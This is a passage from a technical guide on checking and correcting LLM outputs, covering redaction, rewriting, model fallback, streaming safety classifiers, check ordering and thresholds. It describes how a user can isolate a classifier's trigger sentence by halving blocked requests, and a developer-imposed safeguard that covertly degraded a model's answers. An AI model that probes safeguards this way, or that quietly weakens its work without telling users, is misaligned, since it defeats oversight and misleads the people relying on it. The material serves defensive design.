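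Two American court cases show what can happen when lawyers rely on AI to correct faulty text. In Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

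The second case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, involved more review and a much heavier penalty. The defendant's lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review (National Law Review, 2026). He never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 didn't exist. He cited non-existent cases in two more filings, including his response to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

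These two cases are good evidence that a model's review can't replace a lookup. Searching a court database for each of the 60 names would have shown which cases were missing, however convincing they looked. In Louisiana, the clerk had identified the type of fault, and searching each cited decision for the exact words would have exposed any quotation that wasn't there. Neither case gives a failure rate for AI review, because briefs that a model corrected successfully don't lead to sanctions. The *Flycatcher* account is also the lawyer's own.

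A retry makes more sense if the application gives the model new information, such as the text of the decision or the result of a failed lookup, because the model can then revise its answer against that evidence.

### Before the rewritten text goes out

The application should run every output check again on a rewritten answer, including the checks the original passed. A model that corrects the claim about river gauges may add a fabricated citation or restore a name that an earlier check had masked. Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected any rewrite that contained a number, date or name absent from the source, and then repeated the support check. Only 913 of the 1,686 proposed rewrites passed.

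The application should also limit the number of attempts, because each rewrite is another chance for a wrong claim to get past the detector. Suppose every rewrite of a claim is still wrong, and the detector misses 20% of wrong versions at random. The chance that at least one gets through is 20% after one attempt, $1 - 0.8^3$ or 49% after three, and 89% after ten. In practice, misses aren't fully random, so the chance may rise more slowly. A low limit would probably prevent few successful corrections, since Masimov and colleagues' system needed only 1.3 rounds of correction on average. After two or three failures, the application should delete the claim or discard the whole answer.

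The application should log the original draft, the detector's verdict and the final text. Otherwise nobody can count how many sound claims the rewriting damaged. The tool from Khajavi and colleagues similarly keeps the first model's verdict for a person to audit when a second model overrides it.

A log of original drafts would collect every secret the check masked, so few people should have access to it, and the application should delete entries after a fixed period. For keys and long random passwords, the application can store a hash instead of the value, which is enough to identify the one that leaked.

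Readers need a note if the application removed a claim, changed a figure or replaced a source, but not if it only corrected a page number. Small changes of wording can matter too. In the cardiology guidelines, "is recommended" is stronger than "should be considered", so swapping them can affect a patient's treatment. The note should appear next to the change and give the reason, such as "We removed a figure here because we found no source for it", without repeating anything the check redacted. If a program receives the answer, the note needs its own field, or the program may treat it as part of the data.

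## Replacing the whole answer, and choosing between the three

If a draft has nothing worth saving, or two or three attempts to rewrite it have failed, the application has to discard it and deliver something else.

### Forms of replacement

The quickest replacement is a fixed refusal, such as "I can't help with that." It can't contain a new factual error, because the developer wrote it in advance, but it can still reveal information. If someone asks for Tom Hale's diagnosis and the assistant says it isn't allowed to share the diagnosis, the user learns that there is one. It's safer to use the same wording whether or not the record exists.

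For a factual question, the application can reply that it doesn't know. NVIDIA's toolkit replaces an answer that fails the hallucination check with a message such as "I don't know the answer to that", and one that fails the check against retrieved documents with a refusal. Saying "I don't know" seems better in both cases, since the user asked for nothing improper. It's the wrong message for the burglar's story, where it would be untrue and would encourage the pupil to rephrase the request.

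The application can also ask the model for a safer partial answer. The tenant with the withheld deposit could get an explanation of how to make a claim, without any case law. Unlike in a rewrite, the model starts again from the question without the faulty draft, so it's less likely to repeat the fault. The new answer still has to pass every check.

A person can take over when a wrong answer and no answer would both do harm, as with a question about a child's dose of medicine. Few services could have a person review every flagged answer. The hypothetical detector that flagged 67 answers in 1,000 would flag 67,000 a day in a service that gives a million answers a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 280 people working eight-hour days.

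Finally, another model can answer instead.

### Delivering the answer with a warning

In the warning mode of NeMo Guardrails' hallucination check, the application keeps the whole answer and adds a caution. NVIDIA's sample wording is "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate."

With a warning, a false alarm does little harm because the reader still gets the sound answer. But the sample warning doesn't identify the doubtful claim, so the reader has to check the whole answer or none of it. With the same hypothetical detector, most warnings would accompany sound answers, and people would soon stop reading them.

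A warning doesn't help when reading the text causes the harm. For example, someone who sees a live payment key still has it, even if a warning follows.

### When a less capable model answers

Anthropic built this form of replacement into Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers for dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags an exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in Fable 5's place. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that this is far better for the user than a refusal. It expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

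Switching models improves safety only if the substitute lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives good evidence of such a gap in cybersecurity. In a test of writing exploits for known Firefox flaws, the unguarded model succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But a much weaker model could probably explain the lock in the burglar's story just as well, so passing that request to a second model would help only if the second model refused or its answer went through the same check.

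Anthropic has since changed the substitutes and extended the arrangement to newer models. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Distillation here means extracting a model's reasoning or answers to train a competing model.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
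|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible dangerous uses | Opus 5 answers | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5 doesn't switch when the subject is biology, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company. The choice of action therefore depends on the model as well as the subject.

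In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the substitute model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message. The classifiers also examine files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can cause a switch.

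### Blocks before and during an answer

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop an exchange before the model has produced any output or partway through the answer. Anthropic doesn't limit either timing to particular subjects. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the model has already received the prompt, so *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, can't be right about those cases when it reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In one cybersecurity test, Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

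The developer's request settings determine what happens to text the user has already seen. *Streaming* sends the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. A *server-side fallback* is a setting that makes Anthropic's servers retry the request on another model.

| | Blocked before any output | Blocked partway through |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | The answer is empty | The developer may hold part of an answer and should discard it |
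| Fallback, streaming | The substitute's answer comes first | The partial text stays, and the substitute continues from it |
| Fallback, not streaming | Only the substitute's answer arrives | The partial text is gone, and the substitute starts afresh |
| Charge for the blocked attempt | Biology, frontier-model and distillation blocks cost the normal rate; others are free | The input and the text written so far cost the normal rate |

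Keeping the partial text makes the answer read smoothly, but if the classifier acts late, the flagged passage stays on the screen. A developer worried about harmful text should remove the partial text from the display and request a new answer.

On the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model, a substitute model answers a blocked request only if the developer asks for one. Otherwise, the request returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. The default fallback setting has no recommended substitute for distillation, so requests blocked for that reason are still refused.

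When a substitute answers, the response includes the model's name and a marker where the switch happened. For about an hour, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the substitute. Those turns have no marker, so the developer has to check the response's usage record to identify them.

Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* describes an earlier practice for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The text stopped with no added message, and the developer had to explain why.

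The charges have changed too. The launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), told developers that a block before any output cost nothing. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for such blocks in the three categories where it measures few false alarms, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Developers also pay for the substitute model's answer, at that model's rates. Part of the cost arises because the substitute can't reuse the first model's stored copy of the processed conversation, and Anthropic refunds that part (*Fallback credit*). Most developers get the refund automatically, but those who write their own retry code have five minutes to claim it.

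### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, and it didn't tell users when a limit applied. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's passage on this. Fable 5 kept answering, but the safeguard made its answers worse by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

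After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy by 11 June, two days after the launch. Willison (2026) reprints the company's statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff".

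Press accounts differ on what Anthropic had hidden. WinBuzzer names distillation. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this. Anthropic's own words contradict both. Its statement concerns only the safeguards for frontier language-model development, and the original system card listed distillation among the visible ones. The card also disclosed the hidden limits and specified that Fable 5 would *not* fall back to another model. (The launch post didn't mention them, so someone who read only that wouldn't have known.)

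The case for disclosure is that a user may take a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports critics' view that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't. A researcher might build on bad code, or publish a benchmark score that reflects the safeguard instead of the model. Even users whose answers were never weakened would have reason to doubt a poor answer on a related subject. The method was also hard to control. Anthropic found that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, though it launched a later version.

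Anthropic argued for hiding the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. Suppose a forbidden request has 16 sentences and one of them sets off the classifier. Someone who sees each refusal can cut the request in half, see which half is blocked, and isolate the sentence in four tries. Anthropic said that making a visible safeguard robust to this takes time, while a hidden one can cover a narrower range and raise very few false alarms. Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

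The argument has some merit, but hiding a safeguard only slows a determined attacker. Someone building a training system can find out that an answer is poor by running its code or comparing it with another model's answer. Honest users have less reason to make that comparison, so the secrecy probably misleads them more than the people it targets.

A notice also doesn't have to reveal much. Anthropic's API returns a broad category and doesn't identify the words that caused the block. Charging for refusals makes probing only slightly more expensive. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. Rate limits and searching for accounts with many refusals seem likely to hinder probing more.

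Making the restriction visible didn't answer every objection. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which a notice doesn't change. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and treats the hidden filter as the damaging part.

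### Scoring an answer from the substitute

Because of the switch, some of "Fable 5's" answers come from Opus 4.8, which complicates testing. The evaluators covered in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* handled this in different ways.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, counted the substitute's answers as Fable 5's. About 8% of the tasks in its index fell back to the substitute, and Fable 5 ranked first with a blended score of 64.9.

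Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied correct answers to about 38% of those questions.

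In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the switch, because the two groups contain different tasks. The overall pass rate was 22.0%.

Anthropic also published blended scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs fell back partway. It scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the unguarded model and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If each of those refusals had counted as a failure, Fable 5 couldn't have scored above 79.1%. Anthropic reported no Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, a test of reconstructing programs from their compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work.

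The blended score is right for people who use the apps, since it describes the answers they get. A developer who calls the API without a fallback should use the score that counts refusals as failures. Neither of these scores measures what the model itself can do. Whichever score evaluators publish, they should also report the share of answers that another model wrote. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's testing tool, Inspect, automatically records which model produced each response.

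### Redaction, rewriting and replacement compared

| | Redaction | Rewriting | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What survives | Everything outside the masked part | Whatever the rewriter leaves alone | Nothing from the draft, unless a substitute continues it |
| What the reader can tell | Where something is missing, if the mask is visible | Nothing, without a note | That the application refused; with a substitute model, nothing without a label |
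| New errors possible | Broken grammar, an invalid record, a claim that has lost its context | New false claims or sources, and damage to sound claims | None in a fixed message; any of the usual ones in a new answer |
| Delay | Almost none | One or more model calls, and the checks again | Almost none for a fixed message; a whole new answer from a model; longer for a person |
| Cost of a false alarm | One harmless detail | A sound passage, which may become wrong | The whole answer, or the difference between a better and a weaker one |

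The last row shows why a good substitute lets a company use a broader classifier. The company can tolerate many more false alarms if each one gives the user a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. Users still notice the false alarms, though. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after suspending access to it, it acknowledged that a new classifier was flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 switches less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved organisations fewer restrictions, for people whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifiers.

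### Secrets

Redaction usually works well for a single leaked key, because the key has clear boundaries and the text around it doesn't help anyone reconstruct it. If a random key of 32 characters sits in a configuration file, masking all 32 leaves the file useful and the key as hard to guess as before. The delay is negligible, and a false alarm hides only one string from the developer.

Replacing the whole answer is better than masking when a mask would leave little of it. If a user asks for the admin password and the draft is "It's bluebird7", a mask would leave "It's [PASSWORD]", which confirms that the assistant has it. Replacement is also better when an answer paraphrases a confidential system prompt, since there may be no single phrase to mask. Rewriting is generally a poor choice for secrets, because the rewriting model has to read the secret and could repeat it.

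Practice differs most on personal data. NVIDIA's documentation shows the same detector either blocking the whole answer or masking each item. Masking makes sense for a stray phone number, but blocking is safer if the rest of the answer would still identify the person.

### Harmful instructions

Redaction rarely suits instructions, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose the burglar's story explains the lock in six steps and the check masks the fourth. A reader may be able to work out the missing step from the ones before and after it. The mask also shows which step matters most, so the reader can ask another chatbot for that one alone.

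Redaction would also have to find every useful detail. If ten sentences each contain one and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each, it has only a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of catching all ten. Replacing the whole answer requires the same detector to flag only one of them.

A rewrite has a similar weakness, since a model working from the draft may keep the method and only soften the wording. It's better to discard the draft and either refuse or write a new story that doesn't explain how the lock is opened. The application should also remove the draft from the conversation history, or the next answer may build on it.

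One exception might be a long history of burglary that contains a single paragraph of working instructions. If nothing else in the text depends on that paragraph, cutting it could be enough. Masking also works for an abusive word or a command meant for the next program that reads the text.

Anthropic offers a weaker model's answer on many cybersecurity questions but blocks distillation attempts on Opus 5 outright. Both choices are reasonable if the weaker model's answers add little danger on cybersecurity questions but would give something valuable to people attempting distillation.

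### Citations

A fabricated or unsupported citation rarely justifies discarding the whole answer, because the rest may be sound. Correcting the reference, or rewriting or deleting the claim, is usually enough.

Replacing the whole answer is better when the claim is the whole answer. If the tenant asked for a case that proves the landlord wrong and the only case in the draft is invented, the honest reply is that the assistant couldn't find one, not that none exists.

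Warning mode fits citations that remain uncertain, except in work such as a court filing, where a lawyer under time pressure might delete the warning and file the citation.

### Malformed output

If repairs and retries fail, the application should replace a malformed record with a structured error. A fixed sentence such as "I don't know" or a warning appended to the record would break the receiving program, just as the malformed record would.

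A second model can also produce the record, since it may not share the first model's formatting fault. But the developer should test it on the same schemas beforehand, and compare the values as well as the format.

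## Ordering the checks and checking text as it streams

An application that looks for all four faults runs several checks on the same draft. Their order matters because one check's edit can introduce a fault that an earlier check was meant to catch.

### One answer through every check

Suppose a research assistant has to return a record with an answer, its sources, a note and a confidence rating of "low", "medium" or "high". Someone asks whether cheap river gauges are accurate in hot weather, and the model returns this invented draft:

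```json
{
  "answer": "Cheap river gauges read 4 cm too high in hot weather [1]. A sunshade removes most of the error [2].",
  "sources": {
    "1": "Okafor and Lindqvist (2021), Thermal drift in low-cost river gauges",
    "2": "Brandt (2017), Shading ultrasonic level sensors"
  },
  "note": "Data fetched with key rg_live_7Qm2xV9tLp4Z"
}
```

The confidence rating is missing, the note contains a live key, and the paper by Okafor and Lindqvist doesn't exist. We assume for this example that Brandt's paper exists.

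The shape check runs first. The record parses, so the later checks can find each field, but the schema check finds that "confidence" is missing. The application leaves the text unchanged for now instead of asking the model to fill in the field, because the model would have to read the key and would base its rating partly on a source that doesn't exist.

Next, the secret scan recognises the key by its prefix. The application masks it and alerts someone to revoke it:

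```json
"note": "Data fetched with key [KEY]"
```

A guard model then reads the record and finds nothing harmful, so the text doesn't change.

The citation lookup finds Brandt's paper but no trace of the other one. The application deletes the fabricated reference along with the claim that relied on it:

```json
"answer": "A sunshade removes most of the error [2].",
"sources": {"2": "Brandt (2017), Shading ultrasonic level sensors"}
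```

The remaining sentence now mentions an error that the answer no longer describes. The support check also finds that Brandt measured a reduction of about a third, which isn't "most". The application sends the model the masked record, the passage from Brandt and a list of everything that needs fixing, including the missing field. The model changes two fields:

```json
"answer": "In one study, a sunshade cut a river gauge's heat-related error by about a third [2].",
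"confidence": "moderate"
```

All the checks run again on the repaired record. The new sentence passes the support check, but the schema check rejects "moderate", which isn't one of the three permitted values. The application returns the validator's message, and the model changes the rating to "medium". Code also replaces the note, which is no use to the reader with its key masked. A third pass finds no faults, and the application delivers this:

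```json
{
  "answer": "In one study, a sunshade cut a river gauge's heat-related error by about a third [2].",
  "sources": {"2": "Brandt (2017), Shading ultrasonic level sensors"},
  "note": "We removed one figure because we found no source for it.",
  "confidence": "medium"
}
```

### Choosing the order

Parsing comes first because the other checks need references separated from notes. If the draft doesn't parse and code can't fix it, the secret scan should run on the raw text before any model is used to repair it.

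Quick local tests should generally come before slow lookups, because a failed test may make the lookup unnecessary. Suppose check A takes time $c_A$ and leads the application to discard a share $p_A$ of answers, and check B takes $c_B$ and discards $p_B$. If the two are independent, running A first takes $c_A + (1-p_A)\,c_B$ on average, and running B first takes $c_B + (1-p_B)\,c_A$. A should go first if

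$$\frac{c_A}{p_A} < \frac{c_B}{p_B}.$$

For example, a guard model that takes 0.06 seconds per answer and discards 1% of answers averages 6 seconds of checking per discarded answer. A citation lookup that takes 2 seconds and discards 2% averages 100 seconds. The guard model should therefore go first, even though it discards fewer answers.

The formula applies only to checks that can end the process. Masking a key saves no time, but it still belongs near the start because later steps may send the text to outside services. The secret scan should also run on answers the application will discard for another reason, since someone still has to revoke any leaked key.

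When a failed check means discarding the whole answer, the application should skip the remaining checks and any repairs. If the draft had explained how to poison a river, the application would not need to check whether Brandt's paper exists.

After an edit, every check has to run again, but some of the work can be reused. The lookup has already confirmed Brandt's paper, so it only has to check references that the model added or changed.

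### Running checks in parallel

Checks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. If the guard model takes 0.3 seconds, the support check 0.8 and the lookup 2, they take 3.1 seconds in sequence and 2 in parallel. Making the first two faster wouldn't reduce the parallel time, because the lookup would still take 2 seconds.

NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* recommends running independent checks in parallel if they spend most of their time waiting for a model or an outside service. It advises against this for checks that keep the processor busy, because they compete for the same hardware. Ten references, for example, can be looked up in parallel, since each request mostly waits for a database.

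The drawback is that the application runs some checks it doesn't need. It can cancel the others once one check discards the answer, but an outside service may already have charged for its work. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes the same trade-off at an earlier stage. The input rails and the main model start together, so a safe request gets its answer sooner, but an unsafe one wastes some of the model's work. This method works only when the application doesn't stream the answer.

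Running checks in parallel causes problems when they edit the text. Suppose the secret scan returns the trace's draft with the key masked, while the citation check returns it with the false claim deleted. Each version still contains the fault that the other removed, so the application keeps a fault whichever one it uses. NVIDIA warns that input rails can produce errors if they change text while running in parallel, and recommends running them in sequence. The same reasoning applies to output checks.

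To run checks in parallel, a developer can have each one report proposed edits, each with a position and a replacement, and let one piece of code apply them all to the original text. That code should work from the end of the text to the beginning. If it first deletes a 55-character claim that starts at character 40, a key that started at character 120 will move to character 65, and a mask applied at the old position will miss it.

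If two checks mark overlapping stretches of text for masking, the code should mask everything that either of them marked. If one check requires masking a key and another requires rewriting the sentence around it, the code should mask the key first so that the rewriting model never receives it. A deletion makes any edit inside the deleted text unnecessary, and a decision to discard the answer overrides all other edits.

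### A documented deployment: PLLuM's Guard

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes Guard, a program that sits between users and the PLLuM family of Polish language models. Guard checks both requests and answers, and is built on the open-source framework Guardrails AI.

It starts by masking personal data. Presidio, the detector that performed poorly on sensitive details in the tests from Vats and colleagues, finds names, addresses and identity numbers, and Guard replaces them with labels such as [PERSON]. This happens before any filtering or correction, so the later steps never handle the original data. If someone added a citation check, the masking would have to skip references, because otherwise the lookup would receive "[PERSON] and [PERSON] (2021)".

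Guard's filters include a list of banned words and patterns, along with three small classifiers for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. Kocoń and colleagues trained the classifiers on Polish text. If a whole answer fails a filter, Guard can prompt the model to revise it, then rerun the filters and deliver the corrected version. It can send a fixed message instead.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
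|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful-content classifier | 0.913 | 0.936 |
| Erotic-content classifier | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| Verbal-aggression classifier | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| All of Guard, neutral prompts | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| All of Guard, adversarial prompts | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The aggression classifier is much weaker than the other two. Its published F1 score is 0.76, but its precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.68 give an F1 of 0.66. The higher figure may be an average that includes how well the classifier recognises harmless text.

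The last two rows come from 1,600 test items, 1,000 of them disallowed. An independent ethics board wrote the items and nobody used them in training, so the results are better evidence than a test by the developers alone. But they cover the system as a whole and don't show how often the request for a revision produced an acceptable answer. Kocoń and colleagues also say that Guard keeps 94% "helpfulness" on harmless queries. The only 94% in their results is the share of correct verdicts, which doesn't measure whether the answers were useful.

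When Guard streams an answer, it collects each full sentence, checks it and then sends it. At the first violation, it ends the stream and sends a refusal. It turns correction off because the user may already have read the sentences that a revision would change. Kocoń and colleagues note that rewriting mid-stream would require the user's software to retract text.

### Streaming in NeMo Guardrails

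NVIDIA's toolkit normally waits for the complete answer and checks it once. A developer can switch on streaming to reduce the wait. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that in 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without.

The streaming mode checks the answer in pieces. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each piece has 200 new tokens by default, and each check also rereads the last 50 tokens of the piece before. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second covers 151 to 400, and the third covers 351 to 600. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs five checks, which read 1,200 tokens in total.

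By default, the `stream_first` setting sends text to the reader before the check runs. It was on in the timing test, so the 0.55 seconds was measured on unchecked text. If a check fails, the stream ends with a JSON error message, but the reader may already have the faulty passage. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves it to the calling application to handle that, for example by clearing the screen.

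With `stream_first` off, nobody sees a piece until it has passed the check, so users wait longer. If the model writes 60 tokens per second, the first 200 take 3.3 seconds, plus the time the check takes. For a short answer, that is hardly faster than not streaming.

Smaller pieces reduce the wait but give the detector less context. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 tokens for checks such as hallucination detection, and says that pieces of 128 tokens appear sooner but the detector may miss faults that cross a boundary. Smaller pieces also require more checks, each of which can raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of sound pieces and its errors are independent, a sound answer has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly cut off when split into five pieces and an 18% chance when split into 20.

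### A key that crosses a boundary

Suppose an answer contains a 40-token key that runs from token 180 to token 219. The first window ends at token 200, so it contains only the first 21 tokens of the key, and a pattern that needs the whole key won't match. The second window starts at token 151 and contains the whole key. But even with `stream_first` off, the reader already received the first 21 tokens of the key when the first window passed, so the check can only stop the other 19. With `stream_first` on, the reader has the whole key by the time the check finds it.

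A longer item may not appear whole in any window. For example, a 52-token item that runs from token 150 to token 201 ends one token after the first window and starts one token before the second. An item of up to 51 tokens always fits in some window. If it starts at token 150 or earlier, it ends by token 200, and if it starts later, the second window contains all of it. In general, an overlap of $k$ tokens guarantees a complete view only of items up to $k+1$ tokens long.

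If an item of $L$ tokens, where $L$ is between 52 and 200, is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance that it never appears whole is $(L-51)/200$. At 100 tokens, that is about 25%. Some long secrets are still easy to catch. For example, a private-key file usually begins with a fixed header line that a short pattern can match.

The application can fix this by holding back the end of each piece until the next check. To catch items of up to $L$ tokens, it has to hold back the last $L-1$ tokens. An item still incomplete at the end of a window has at most $L-1$ tokens inside it, so everything before the last $L-1$ tokens is safe to send. The next window also has to include all the tokens held back.

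With NVIDIA's overlap of 50 tokens, the application would check tokens 1 to 200 but send only 1 to 150. The second check would cover tokens 151 to 400 and find the key before the application had sent any of it, so the application could mask the key and continue. It would then send tokens 151 to 350. When the answer ends, the application sends the remaining tokens once they pass the check.

None of the four streaming settings NVIDIA lists covers this, so a developer would have to add a separate buffer. IBM's *base buffered processor* describes a similar approach, in which a pattern matcher keeps the end of one piece of text and joins it to the next.

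Holding back text makes tokens 151 to 200 wait until the model has written token 400, which takes another 3.3 seconds at 60 tokens per second. But a pattern search is fast enough to run after every token, which keeps the text only 39 tokens, or about 0.65 seconds, behind the model. So it makes sense to run the secret scan this way and give the guard model larger pieces.

### Classifiers trained on unfinished text

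An ordinary guard model learns from complete answers and can make many more mistakes on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on complete answers and then ran them after every token. The models wrongly stopped between 12% and 37% of harmless answers, and the largest did worst.

The paper's alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns to score each token. Its training data contains 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. These labels are crude, because "kitchen" in a harmful sentence gets the same label as "poison". To compensate, the monitor also learns to judge the answer as a whole, and training penalises it for calling an answer harmful without scoring any of its tokens as harmful.

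It stops an answer after $k$ harmful tokens. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. With $k$ chosen on separate validation data, the largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average it needed only the first 18% of an answer.

These results are probably better than a service would get. The test data has the same sources and labels as the training data, and nearly 99% of the harmful answers respond to harmful prompts, which the monitor also reads. It can't rely on the prompt alone, because thousands of harmless answers also respond to harmful prompts. But the 18% shows little about how quickly the monitor would react if an innocent conversation turned harmful.

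Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to find the token at which an answer becomes unsafe. To label the training data, its developers cut each unsafe answer off after successive tokens and had several models continue it from each point. They marked a token as the boundary if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judging model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. They included the judge because models can continue harmless text in harmful ways. To reduce false alarms, the guard stops an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row.

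The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports a loss of about two points in accuracy from judging partial text. The loss was somewhat larger for the 8-billion-parameter version on six English test sets for answers, where its average F1 in strict mode fell from 83.6 to 80.4.

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe, instead predicts where the answer is heading. For each partial answer in the training data, four models write four continuations each, and a judge scores the harm in each completed answer from 0 to 1. The training target is the average,

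$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O_m,$$

where $O_m$ is the score of continuation $m$ and $M$ is 16. If the burglar's story has reached "He slid the pick into the lock and", and 12 of the 16 continuations give working instructions and score 1 while the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. A guard that looks for a boundary might still call that text safe.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions. The timing columns come from 813 unsafe answers, and the last column comes from harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones.

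| Guard | Average F1 on answers | Stopped by the end of the marked unsafe sentence | Stopped later | Never stopped | Harmless answers wrongly stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe answers without raising more false alarms. However, in 91% of the unsafe answers the marked sentence was the first one, so the test mostly covers answers that are harmful from the start. Even when the guard stopped an answer "on time", the reader could have seen nearly all of the marked sentence.

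A check that predicts harm will stop some answers that would have turned out harmless. Kavumba and colleagues made StreamGuard react earlier by training it on the worst continuation instead of the average. It then stopped 95.1% of the unsafe answers on time, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

These guards add little delay. In the tests by Kavumba and colleagues, a decision took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, less than an 8-billion-parameter model took to write one token. *PGuard* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the work further. The guard can score only every few tokens, since harm usually takes a phrase or more to appear, and it can pass flagged text to a slower model for a second check, much as Anthropic's classifiers do.

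### Why citations and schemas usually have to wait

A citation check needs the complete reference, because it can't look up a fragment such as "Okafor and Lind". Checking whether the source supports the claim also requires the complete claim. For example, "Rents rose across the north" might match its source only after the model adds "except in York".

The application can look up each reference as soon as it is complete, while the model continues writing, so readers of a long answer may not notice much of the delay. It can show the prose and hold back each citation until the lookup finishes, but if the reference turns out to be fabricated, the reader has already seen the claim. For medical or legal answers, it's safer to hold back the whole sentence. Labels such as R9 don't require this wait, because code can immediately compare them with the list of retrieved records.

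A schema check can spot some errors early, such as a quotation mark where a number should begin. But it can't report a missing field until the closing bracket arrives, because the model might still write that field. Streaming a record is usually of little use, since most programs can't use an incomplete one.

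## Setting thresholds and testing the checks

Many detectors return a score, and the application acts when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

### Working out a threshold from costs

In this invented example, a service gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them faulty, and each fault that reaches a reader costs £50. A detector scores every answer from 0 to 100. If a person reviews the flagged answers, each review costs £1. If code deletes them instead, each sound answer deleted costs £5.

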